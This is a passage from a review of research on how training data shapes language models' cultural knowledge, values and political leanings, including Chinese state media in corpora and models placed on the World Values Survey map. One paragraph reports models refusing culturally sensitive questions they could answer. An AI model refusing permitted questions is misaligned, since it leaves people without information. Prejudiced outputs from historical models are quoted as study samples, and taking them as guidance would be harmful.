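Splitting words into tokens makes this worse. A tokenizer usually builds its vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together, so a common word becomes a single token. The Arabic word for the dish makloube also means "flipped", so both meanings start as the same token and the model has to separate them using the surrounding words. Models performed worst on place names that were a single token, particularly those with other meanings, and better on names split into several. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model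 trained only on Arabic with a very large vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. Single-token names also tend to be the most frequent, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the tokens themselves.

Adding more Arabic text to correct a Western skew might therefore help with rare dishes but do little for makloube. These tests also measure only whether models recognise names, so a model that fails to recognise a dish has not necessarily adopted Western ideas about food.

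The pattern is less consistently Western in other languages. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for nine Asian languages, with 19,530 names and 2,173 passages. One passage, in translation, is "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ____". For sentences that only an Asian name suited, four models still gave a Western name a higher probability than an Asian one in 30–40% of comparisons in most languages. The share was only slightly higher for sentences that suited any culture, so the models made little use of clues like "Korea". However, names that the software splits into more pieces, or tokens, may score lower regardless of their culture, because a name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

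However, models were often more accurate with Asian names than Western ones when they had to extract names from a passage, though Llama and Qwen showed the reverse in Vietnamese and Urdu. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the best of the four models at choosing suitable names in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Naous and colleagues suggest that its training corpus may contain more relevant text, but Alibaba has not published the corpus. They found that models tended to perform better in a language when more of their token vocabulary was in its script, which is an indirect sign of how much text in that script the developers used.

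### How knowledge passes between languages

A model can also learn about a culture in one language and use that knowledge in another. Its Korean answers about Korean customs may come partly from English pages about Korea, so counting only Korean pages can be misleading.

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025) estimated how much cultural knowledge passes between languages when a model is trained. They trained a small model from scratch on English Wikipedia with all non-Latin characters removed, then continued its pretraining separately on Korean, Chinese, Tibetan and Mongolian text. For each language, they trained two versions on the same sentences and their English translations. In one, each sentence appeared beside its translation, which helped the model connect the two languages. In the other, the researchers scattered the sentences and translations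 as separate documents. If the first version answered more questions about a culture correctly, the difference was their estimate of the knowledge transferred.

Knowledge of Korean and Han Chinese culture passed both into and out of English, while knowledge of Tibetan and Mongolian culture passed mainly into English. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how often the facts they tested appeared in each corpus, which they estimated by counting the documents that contained them, relative to the size of the corpus. Facts about Tibetan culture were about 60 times as concentrated in the Tibetan corpus as in English Wikipedia, so the model could learn relatively little about Tibet from English Wikipedia. Facts about Mongolian culture were 24 times as concentrated in the Mongolian corpus. For Korean the ratio was less than two, and for Chinese the concentrations were about equal.

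Individual facts followed the same pattern. Those that passed from English into another language appeared in an average of 9.0 English documents, compared with 4.2 for all the facts tested. But the model was tiny, with half a billion parameters, and it answered only about a quarter to two-fifths of the questions correctly, while guessing would get a quarter on questions with four options. The comparison between versions is well designed, but the differences are a few percentage points, and larger models may connect languages without side-by-side translations.

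Other work supports the role of frequency. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed every mention of certain subjects from a Persian corpus, so that a model could learn about them only in English. The more often the English text mentioned a subject, the better the model answered questions about it in Persian. Learning directly from Persian text raised accuracy by a further 24 percentage points. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models sometimes recalled facts in a language whose training text rarely mentioned them, and attributed this to transfer from English. Both studies tested general facts rather than customs or values.

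### Knowledge inside the model and knowledge in its answers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each turning one set of numbers into another. The last set determines the probability of each possible next token. Researchers can search the earlier sets for cultural information that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, had three open models answer questions about 14 countries, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday. To get a rough picture of what a model associated with an answer, they copied the model's internal numbers for that answer into a second prompt that led it to list related things. Items distinctive of one country often turned up in the lists for another. The researchers call this flattening, in which a model blurs one culture into a more dominant one. The least represented cultures were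 flattened less, probably because the models had learned too little about them to confuse them with others.

In *CulTrace*, a 2026 revision of the paper, Yu and colleagues used a language model to describe what each layer represented. The descriptions usually identified the topic of a question first, then the culture and finally the answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correct culture first appeared at layer 12.8 on average for questions about China and 13.2 for the United States, but not until layer 21.9 for Algeria. The descriptions often mentioned North Africa before Algeria. The most common wrong country was Japan for Llama and the United States for a Gemma model. Some of these errors may come from the model that wrote the descriptions, and the researchers say it needs further testing.

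A model can contain useful information that later processing keeps out of its answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined culturally sensitive questions that post-trained models refused to answer. At the moment of refusal, the models' internal probabilities for the possible answers matched human survey data better than the answers they gave to other questions. However, the two sets of questions were different, and the refused ones may have been easier to predict.

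Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, looked for the same kind of loss in 18 open models' answers about mythology. They chose 27 roles, such as supreme sky god, and identified the figure who fills each role in each of ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Ukrainian and Chinese. They then trained a simple classifier to identify a figure's tradition from the model's internal numbers, asked the model to choose the figure from ten options, and asked it to name the figure without any options.

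| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal numbers | 79% |
| Model choosing among ten figures | 67% |
| Model naming the figure unaided | 26% |

The most common result in every model, accounting for 65% of the figures on average, was that the classifier identified the tradition correctly but the model gave a wrong name. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, but a gap remained in every model. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent cultural differences internally but lose them when producing an answer.

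The results support a narrower claim, because the classifier worked from a prompt that already contained the figure's name, and another classifier given only the spelling of names reached 60%. Knowing that Perun sounds Slavic, or even picking Perun from a list, is easier than recalling the name from the words "Ukrainian sky god", much as people recognise more names than they can recall. A model might have learned enough to do either of the easier tasks without having learned to recall the name.

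When the models got an unfamiliar god wrong, they tended to refuse, hedge or name another figure from the correct tradition rather than answer Zeus. When a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. The clearest sign of a dominant tradition replacing another was in the multiple-choice test, where 49% of the errors about Roman gods were the Greek equivalent, compared with about 11% if errors had been spread evenly.

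The language of the question mattered too. Asking in English rather than the local language raised the share of figures the model named by 24 percentage points for Greek mythology and 18 for Egyptian, while the local language worked slightly better for Finnish and Chinese. The researchers point out that much of the modern scholarship on Greek and Egyptian myths is in English. Counting a figure as known if the model named it in either language raised the share by 8 points, so asking in only one language underestimates what a model has learned.

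Chelombitko and colleagues argue that more text about neglected cultures would help little with figures whose tradition the classifier can already identify. But if the models recognise these figures but cannot recall them, text that repeatedly connects each name with its role might still help. Training a model on such text would test this.

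## What happens when the pretraining data is changed?

Researchers usually change a model's training text by taking a finished base model and continuing its pretraining on an added corpus. This takes far less compute than training from scratch, but the model keeps much of what it learned before.

### Partisan news and Reddit posts

One early experiment of this kind concerned American politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining separate copies of two small open models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. Each copy then responded to the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. The copies generally moved in the direction of the text they were trained on, whether left or right.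 Most shifts were small, so the added text did not erase the models' existing leanings.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether the shifts mattered in practical tasks. They trained copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each copy. Overall accuracy differed little, but the copies made different mistakes. Copies pretrained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hate speech against groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while copies pretrained on right-leaning text were better at recognising it against white people and men. The copies also tended to miss misinformation from outlets with the same leaning as their pretraining text.

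*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (2024), a review of the field, describes a similar project called CommunityLM, whose developers trained GPT-2 on partisan tweets. The models' answers agreed well with those Americans gave in a national election survey.

The researchers in both projects chose text because it was partisan. An ordinary web corpus mixes many points of view, so a one-sided source in it might be too rare to have any effect.

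### Chinese state media in web corpora

Waight and colleagues first measured how common one such source is. They had about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared the five-word sequences in these articles with those in nearly 190 million Chinese pages from CulturaX, and counted a page as a match if the overlap passed a set threshold. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs shared copied text, and the other judged that 95% did.

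About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. That is roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that named political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the name. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. Other sites had often copied a passage into a page with other content. A developer who excluded government and news sites from a corpus would still keep most of this text.

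Since commercial corpora are secret, Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the same text in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the real ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high as their rate for the other phrases.

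Official language is formulaic, so the models might have guessed the endings without having seen the articles. To check, the researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. They found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary openings and for 6% of the official ones. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, so the models are more likely to have memorised them.

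### Adding scripted news to a model

A model can memorise a government's slogan without becoming more favourable to that government. Waight and colleagues tested whether training on state media made Llama 2 13B more favourable to the Chinese government. Llama 2 suited the test because it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media before. They trained separate copies on scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news, or general Chinese web text from which they had removed anything resembling the state articles. The post-training used about 6,700 examples, nearly all in English.

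The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. OpenAI's GPT-4o then chose which was more favourable to China, that copy's answer or one from a copy that had received only the post-training. After 6,400 articles, the scripted-news copy won almost 80% of these comparisons, compared with about half if the added text had made no difference.

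Some of the answers changed a great deal. The table summarises what the copies answered to two of the questions after 64,000 added examples.

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, under strict government oversight |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but with some problems |
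| General Chinese web text | Yes | Yes, in a multi-party system |

The effect was strongest in Chinese, but scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed answers in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. The change was larger in languages that share more tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became somewhat more favourable. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the copies had not simply become more positive about every government.

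Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect. The effect of the same added text can therefore depend on the training that follows it.

### Commercial models in Chinese and English

Outsiders cannot change the pretraining of a commercial model, but they can test for its effects by asking the same question in different languages. If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, as it did in the Llama experiment, then a commercial model trained on a lot of Chinese state media should give answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

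Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that raters read each pair in a single language and could not tell which answer came from the question asked in Chinese. On average, the nine raters judged that answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

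Using a language model as the judge let the researchers test more models on more questions. The answer to the Chinese-language question won 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but their answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

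Because these questions were blunt (for example, whether a named leader is a dictator), the researchers also collected 952 questions that mention Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, from logs of real ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models they tested again answered more favourably in Chinese.

For the 37-country comparison, the researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English. In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers tended to be more favourable in the national language. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers were similar in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern was much the same when Spanish or Chinese replaced English, although one model departed from it in the comparison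 with Chinese.

The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. When the paper appeared in 2026, Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the country comparison on the newest models. Every model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The pattern also persisted across 38 countries, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability in the national language. The newer models completed far more of the memorised phrases than the older ones did.

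### Other explanations for the gap

The Llama experiment is the strongest part of this evidence because the researchers chose the training data for each copy of the model. It shows that training on scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to a government. The audits found the gap one would expect if this had happened to commercial models, but other causes could also produce that gap.

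The experiment may show the effect of ordinary patriotic writing, because general Chinese web text also made Llama 2 more favourable to China, even without the pages that resembled state articles. When Claude's answers in Chinese are more favourable to the Communist Party, the audit cannot separate the effect of scripted news from that of patriotic writing.

But the state also influences general web text. Censors remove criticism from the Chinese web, and the researchers' collection of state articles includes only part of what officials write or shape. The difference between the copies trained on scripted news and on web text could therefore understate the total effect of media control.

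Comparing scripted with unscripted news from state-controlled media avoids some of these problems, because the articles came from similar newspapers and the researchers matched them by year, length and topic. But the topics were broad categories such as local politics, so the scripted articles may have covered more flattering events.

It is also hard to use this result to estimate the size of the effect in commercial models, partly because Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news last and in one concentrated block. Models tend to retain recent training text better than older text. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, but not by how much.

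The country comparison is a correlation, so something other than state control could explain it. Countries with a free press also tend to have competitive news markets, and Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition encourages negative news. Text from Norway might therefore be harsher about Norwegian politicians even if state control had no effect on text from Turkmenistan. The researchers did rule out the possibility that some languages produce more favourable answers about everything. When they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, favourability generally did not follow press freedom in the same way.

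A developer's choices can also matter. GPT-4o rated answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, as more favourable to China than its own answers on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. Differences in the language of the training text would not easily explain this lean, because it is just as strong in English.

Together, the studies provide good evidence that state media influences commercial models through their training data, but they don't show how much of the gap this influence accounts for.

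### From political attitudes to cultural values

Calling a government democratic partly expresses a value, but it also makes a claim about how the country is run. An answer about whether an eldest child should stay with ageing parents contains much less that anyone could check. Both kinds of answer come from the same training process, so there is no obvious reason why added text could change one and not the other, though the amount of text needed could differ greatly.

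Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and used mostly in one country. Scripted news fits this description unusually well. Thousands of unconnected people write advice about parents, disagreeing with each other and choosing their own words, so it doesn't fit. Religious teaching might come closer, since many sites repeat the same passages.

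The researchers also ran a small study outside politics that tested how models answer questions about vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries. They concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models, particularly in languages confined to one country. This extends the finding to public health, but vaccination schedules are facts, so the study concerns cultural knowledge more than values.

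### Training from scratch on Indonesian text

*IndoBias* (Hanif, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) is more directly about culture, because it tests for stereotypes about Indonesian ethnic, religious and social groups. It also trains every model from scratch, which avoids the problem of adding text late in training.

Their test has 544 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word or phrase. For example, one sentence describes Sundanese people as friendly in daily life, and the other describes them as stiff. The researchers kept a pair only if at least three of five native speakers recognised the stereotype. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so a model with no preference would score 0.5.

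The researchers trained IndoBERT, a small model that learns to fill in missing words, for 500,000 steps on each of six mixtures of text. Three of the mixtures contained only Indonesian:

| Corpus | Final score | Stereotypical sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| CC-100, built from Common Crawl | 0.585 | 318 of 544 pairs |
| Indonesian Wikipedia | 0.555 | 302 of 544 pairs |
| News from the site Liputan6 | 0.546 | 297 of 544 pairs |

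The model trained on web text had the strongest preference for stereotypes, which Hanif and colleagues attribute to the lack of human review. But only 21 pairs separate the highest score from the lowest, and some of that small gap could be chance because the researchers trained one model per mixture. The corpora also differ in subject and style. For example, a forum post about the Sundanese is more likely than an encyclopaedia article to mention whether they are friendly.

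The other mixtures included Javanese and Sundanese text. Replacing a fifth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text with articles in these two languages raised the score in every language tested. Adding Javanese and Sundanese web text to CC-100 also raised most scores, but the mixture with the most local text had a lower score on the Indonesian sentences.

Hanif and colleagues found a similar rise in larger models that other developers had adapted to the region. Sailor2-8B, which its developers built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the stereotypical sentence 6.1 percentage points more often than Qwen2.5-7B did. The increases for two other regional models were 2.9 and 2.0 points.

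Part of this rise may come from the model understanding the language better. A model that barely understands Javanese has to guess, so it will score near 0.5 whatever its training text contains. As it learns the language, it also learns what people say about each other in that language. Developers who add local text to make a model less Western should therefore expect it to pick up local prejudices along with local knowledge. However, the test measures associations, so a model that assigns a high probability to a stereotype might still reject it when a user asks for an opinion.

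### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have changed the data much more by leaving out everything written after a certain year. They train new models on old books and newspapers because telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove what it learned about later events.

One of the largest is Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete 12 sentences based on questions from American opinion surveys. The paper includes three of these sentences with the model's completions. They described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", the death penalty for murder as also justifiable, and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful,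 because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The last answer most likely comes from old text, since few people who train models today would aim for it. However, the set is small, and the researchers made it for a guessing game, not as a survey of the model's values. In the game, 121 people tried to predict Talkie's judgments and 119 others tried to predict those of GPT-5.5. The game needed one fixed answer per sentence, so the researchers sampled several completions of each sentence, discarded any that were incoherent, long or hard to guess, and favoured the position that the model took most often.

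Participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. Among those assigned to Talkie, the average rating fell from 5.49 out of 7 before the game to 4.66 afterwards. In the GPT-5.5 group it hardly changed, going from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's answers were evidently harsher than people had expected of the past. Yakura and colleagues caution that the answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed, because a corpus preserves only part of what people wrote, and many people left no surviving writing.

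Modern views can also enter such a model during post-training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie's post-training inevitably brought in modern habits of language and behaviour, because it relied on feedback from a modern AI. They also report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936, so some later text must have got through its filters. Such leaks would probably make its judgments more modern, so it is harder to attribute its answer on marriage to anything but the old text.

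Luo and colleagues tried to prevent these leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus that ends in 1913. They post-trained it on answers made almost entirely of words from a passage in an old document. TypewriterLM and similar models assigned increasingly low probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff years, while a modern Llama model did not. This confirms that the cutoff shaped the models' knowledge, but the test did not cover moral judgments. Nearly 98% of the corpus came from a collection of Harvard's digitised library books, so any values the model expressed would reflect published authors more than the general public.

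*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, which reproduced some of the period's antisemitism. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote what looked like a demographic analysis, with invented figures that contradicted each other. Given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. The hostile phrase was a common heading in the debates of the time, so these samples show that a prompt can bring out the prejudice, but they provide little evidence of how often it appears unprompted.

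Training on old text also affects a model's results on some tests more than others. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test compared the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but commercial models did better when the models had to write their own answers. For a model trained on historical text, probabilities may therefore be a better guide than written answers to what it learned from its corpus.

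A finer comparison would use a series of models, each trained on text from a different decade. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) approximates this by fine-tuning existing models on books from each decade, but these models keep their modern pretraining. After fine-tuning on books from the 1950s, Llama 3 70B portrayed homemakers as women in 50% of its responses, compared with 40% for the 1960s and 34% for the 1970s. Its other associations followed no such trend. For the same three decades, it portrayed nurses as women in 74%, 84% and 78% of responses, and chief executives as men in 60%, 50% and 62%.

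## Which cultures do language models resemble?

Most studies of this question give a language model a survey written for people and check which countries' respondents answered most like the model. These comparisons measure resemblance but cannot identify its cause.

### The World Values Survey and its map

Social scientists have run the World Values Survey since 1981, in waves several years apart. Interviewers ask people about religion, family, politics, trust and morality. The survey draws large representative samples from 120 countries and territories with more than 90% of the world's population, according to *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). Researchers often combine it with the European Values Study, which includes many of the same questions.

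The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten of the survey's measures into a map with two axes. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the measures.

The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. People score as more traditional if they say that God is very important in their lives, that abortion is never justifiable, that they are very proud of their nationality, or that more respect for authority would be a good thing. They also score as more traditional if they want children to learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence.

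The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. People score closer to the survival end if they put economic and physical security first, say they are unhappy, are wary of trusting others, would never sign a petition, or think homosexuality is never justifiable.

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. The Nordic countries are at the top right, and many African and Muslim-majority countries are at the bottom left. China and Japan are also secular but lie further left than the Nordic countries. The United States is closer to the traditional end than most of northern Europe is.

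The map leaves out many topics. For instance, none of its questions is about what grown children owe their parents, so we can't infer from a model's position what it would advise the eldest child to do.

### From a survey question to a distance

To place a model on the map, researchers turn each question into a prompt. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) gives the prompt for happiness, which asks the model to rate how happy it is from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) and to reply with only a number. Such prompts usually begin by telling the model that it is "an average human being". Because small changes in wording can alter the answer, researchers repeat the question with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen" and average the results.

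The calculation then treats the model like a survey respondent. For each question, software subtracts the average human answer from the model's answer and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. For each axis, it multiplies the results by a set of weights and adds them up. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that account for most of the variation among people. Some researchers use a simpler rule; *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, gives the components of each axis equal weight. The sums give the model's position on the map, and researchers can then measure its straight-line distance to any country.

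That distance compares averages, which can hide disagreement within a country, such as the split among Germans over caring for parents. Other studies therefore compare the whole spread of answers. They take a model's shares from the probabilities it gives to the options, or from many repeated answers. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i, qᵢ is the model's share, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the distance is

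D = √[½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)]

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if people and the model never choose the same option. The example below uses invented shares for the happiness question.

| Answer | People (invented) | Model (invented) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
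| Very happy | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Quite happy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Not very happy | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Not at all happy | 10% | 0% | 5% |

The sum for people is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05), or about 0.132. The model's sum is 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 0.215. The average of the two sums is 0.174, and its square root, 0.417, is the distance. Researchers repeat this for every question and rank the countries by their average distance from the model.

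The formula ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "very happy", a model that always answered "quite happy" and one that always answered "not at all happy" would both be at distance 1. The Wasserstein distance, which some researchers use instead, measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the country's. It would put the first model one step from the country and the second three steps.

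### The first tests

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* tested three multilingual models that fill in missing words. The researchers rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is [blank]", and compared the probabilities that each model gave to "important" and "unimportant". The questions came from the World Values Survey and a survey by the management scholar Geert Hofstede, which first covered IBM employees in 40 countries.

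The researchers translated the sentences into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or a fairly small region, such as Korean, Greek and Bengali. They then checked whether countries that ranked high on a value in the survey also ranked high in a model's answers. The models' answers varied between languages, but the rankings matched only weakly. This test could show whether a model's Korean answers resembled Koreans' answers, but not whether its answers leaned towards the same country's values in every language.

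Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 for such a lean by giving it English texts that clearly expressed a value and examining what it wrote in response. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* summarises their finding as a shift in the values in GPT-3's text towards those dominant in the United States. Johnson's team judged the texts by reading them, so the study gives examples of the shift but doesn't measure its size.

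Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic made a much larger comparison in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys, along with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare these shares with the probabilities that one of Anthropic's models gave each answer. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country brought the answers closer to those of its people, though sometimes in ways that looked like stereotypes.

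### Five OpenAI models on the map

Tao and colleagues used the ten-question map instead. The later version of their paper compares five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 with 107 countries and territories. They asked every question in English, first without naming a country and then telling the model that it was a person born and living in a particular country.

| Model | Closest country | Distance to Jordan | Average distance to all countries | Average distance when the prompt named the country |
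|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden (0.24) | 5.14 | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | 4.19 | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | 4.34 | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | 4.10 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The first three columns of figures describe the models' default answers. Jordan was the country most distant from all four models, and Libya, Tunisia, Ghana and Moldova were also among the most distant. All five models, including GPT-3, leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular.

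A model's average distance from countries depends on where the countries lie on the map as well as on the model. A model in the middle would be moderately close to almost every country, while one in a corner will be far from most of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was very close to Sweden but had a higher average distance than GPT-3 (3.35 against 2.39).

Naming a country in the prompt brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey for 71% of countries and GPT-4 Turbo's for 81%. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could answer much like a Jordanian when prompted to. Its larger distance when no country was named therefore reflects a cultural default more than missing knowledge.

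For Finland, naming the country instead increased GPT-4o's distance, from 0.20 when the prompt named no country to 2.43 when it told the model to answer as a Finn. The distance rose similarly for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra, and for Taiwan it rose from 2.40 to 3.94. Even with the country named, GPT-4o's average distance was 1.57, about the same as the distance between Uruguay and the model's position when no country was named.

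Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean towards self-expression may come from the English prompts, the uneven training data and the values of an American development team, but the map does not show how much each contributes.

### Newer models

In June 2026, The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the article and describes its map. Most models appeared near the rich Western democracies, but they were generally more secular and more in favour of self-expression than those countries. The West differs from the rest of the world in the same direction.

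Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also favoured self-expression, but on the other axis it was, unlike the other models, more traditional than nearly every country. The Economist also tried Talkie, whose corpus contains only old text. Talkie rated God as extremely important, said that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", and believed more strongly in law and order than any frontier model. These more traditional answers are what one would expect if the corpus mattered, because Talkie's text came from a more religious period, but its post-training also differed from that of the frontier models.

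Giving a model an occupation changes its answers less than giving it a nationality. Eren and colleagues told five open models from Meta, Google and OpenAI that they were average people working in one of 234 jobs, then averaged the results by field. Most fields stayed on the self-expression side of the map, and many were near Protestant Europe, especially design, counselling and education. Accounting, insurance and cybersecurity were more secular and closer to the map's Confucian countries. Construction, logistics and law enforcement fell in the middle. Religion and theology moved towards the traditional end and came closest to the English-speaking countries.

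Tests that use dilemmas instead of survey questions have found a similar tendency. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday moral choices. In its review of that work, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models consistently put self-expression values ahead of survival values, though their other preferences varied widely.

The direction of the lean is more certain than its size. *GYROval* uses invented scenarios to score models on the map's two axes. It found that changes in framing could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order.

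### Models from China

Most of the evidence suggests that a model's values don't simply match those of its developer's country, and that Chinese models resemble Americans more than Chinese people. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models matched the United States better than any other country, and that they matched it better than they matched China wherever they were made. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with survey respondents from the two countries and found that all 20 answered more like the Americans.

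But Chinese and American models do differ. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models prioritised individualistic values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as harmony. This is compatible with the two earlier studies, which compared models with people rather than with other models. A Chinese model's answers could favour harmony more than an American model's do and still be closer to an American's answers than to a Chinese person's.

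The developer's country is also a poor predictor of a model's position on the map. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in almost the same place in The Economist's test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were also almost level with each other, and were the furthest towards self-expression. However, two DeepSeek models, R1 and the newer V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis.

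Tunguz, an investor, attributes that last gap to different post-training. He may be right, but two models from one company can also be trained on different corpora. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation, cites earlier work that supports the emphasis on post-training. In that work, American and Chinese models clustered more by their developers' alignment strategy than by nationality.

Political questions can divide models more clearly. In The Economist's test, DeepSeek's model strongly opposed Taiwan's independence, while other models' answers varied. On same-sex marriage, all the models in that comparison agreed. A Chinese model may match the Chinese government's position on sovereignty but give answers on family and sexuality that few survey respondents in China would give.

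### Which country a model assumes

Researchers can also ask models ordinary questions whose answers depend on the country, without naming a country. An early study, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), asked models in languages other than English for things such as public holidays and songs. The OpenAI models often gave answers from English-speaking culture, and GPT-4 did so more often than an older OpenAI model.

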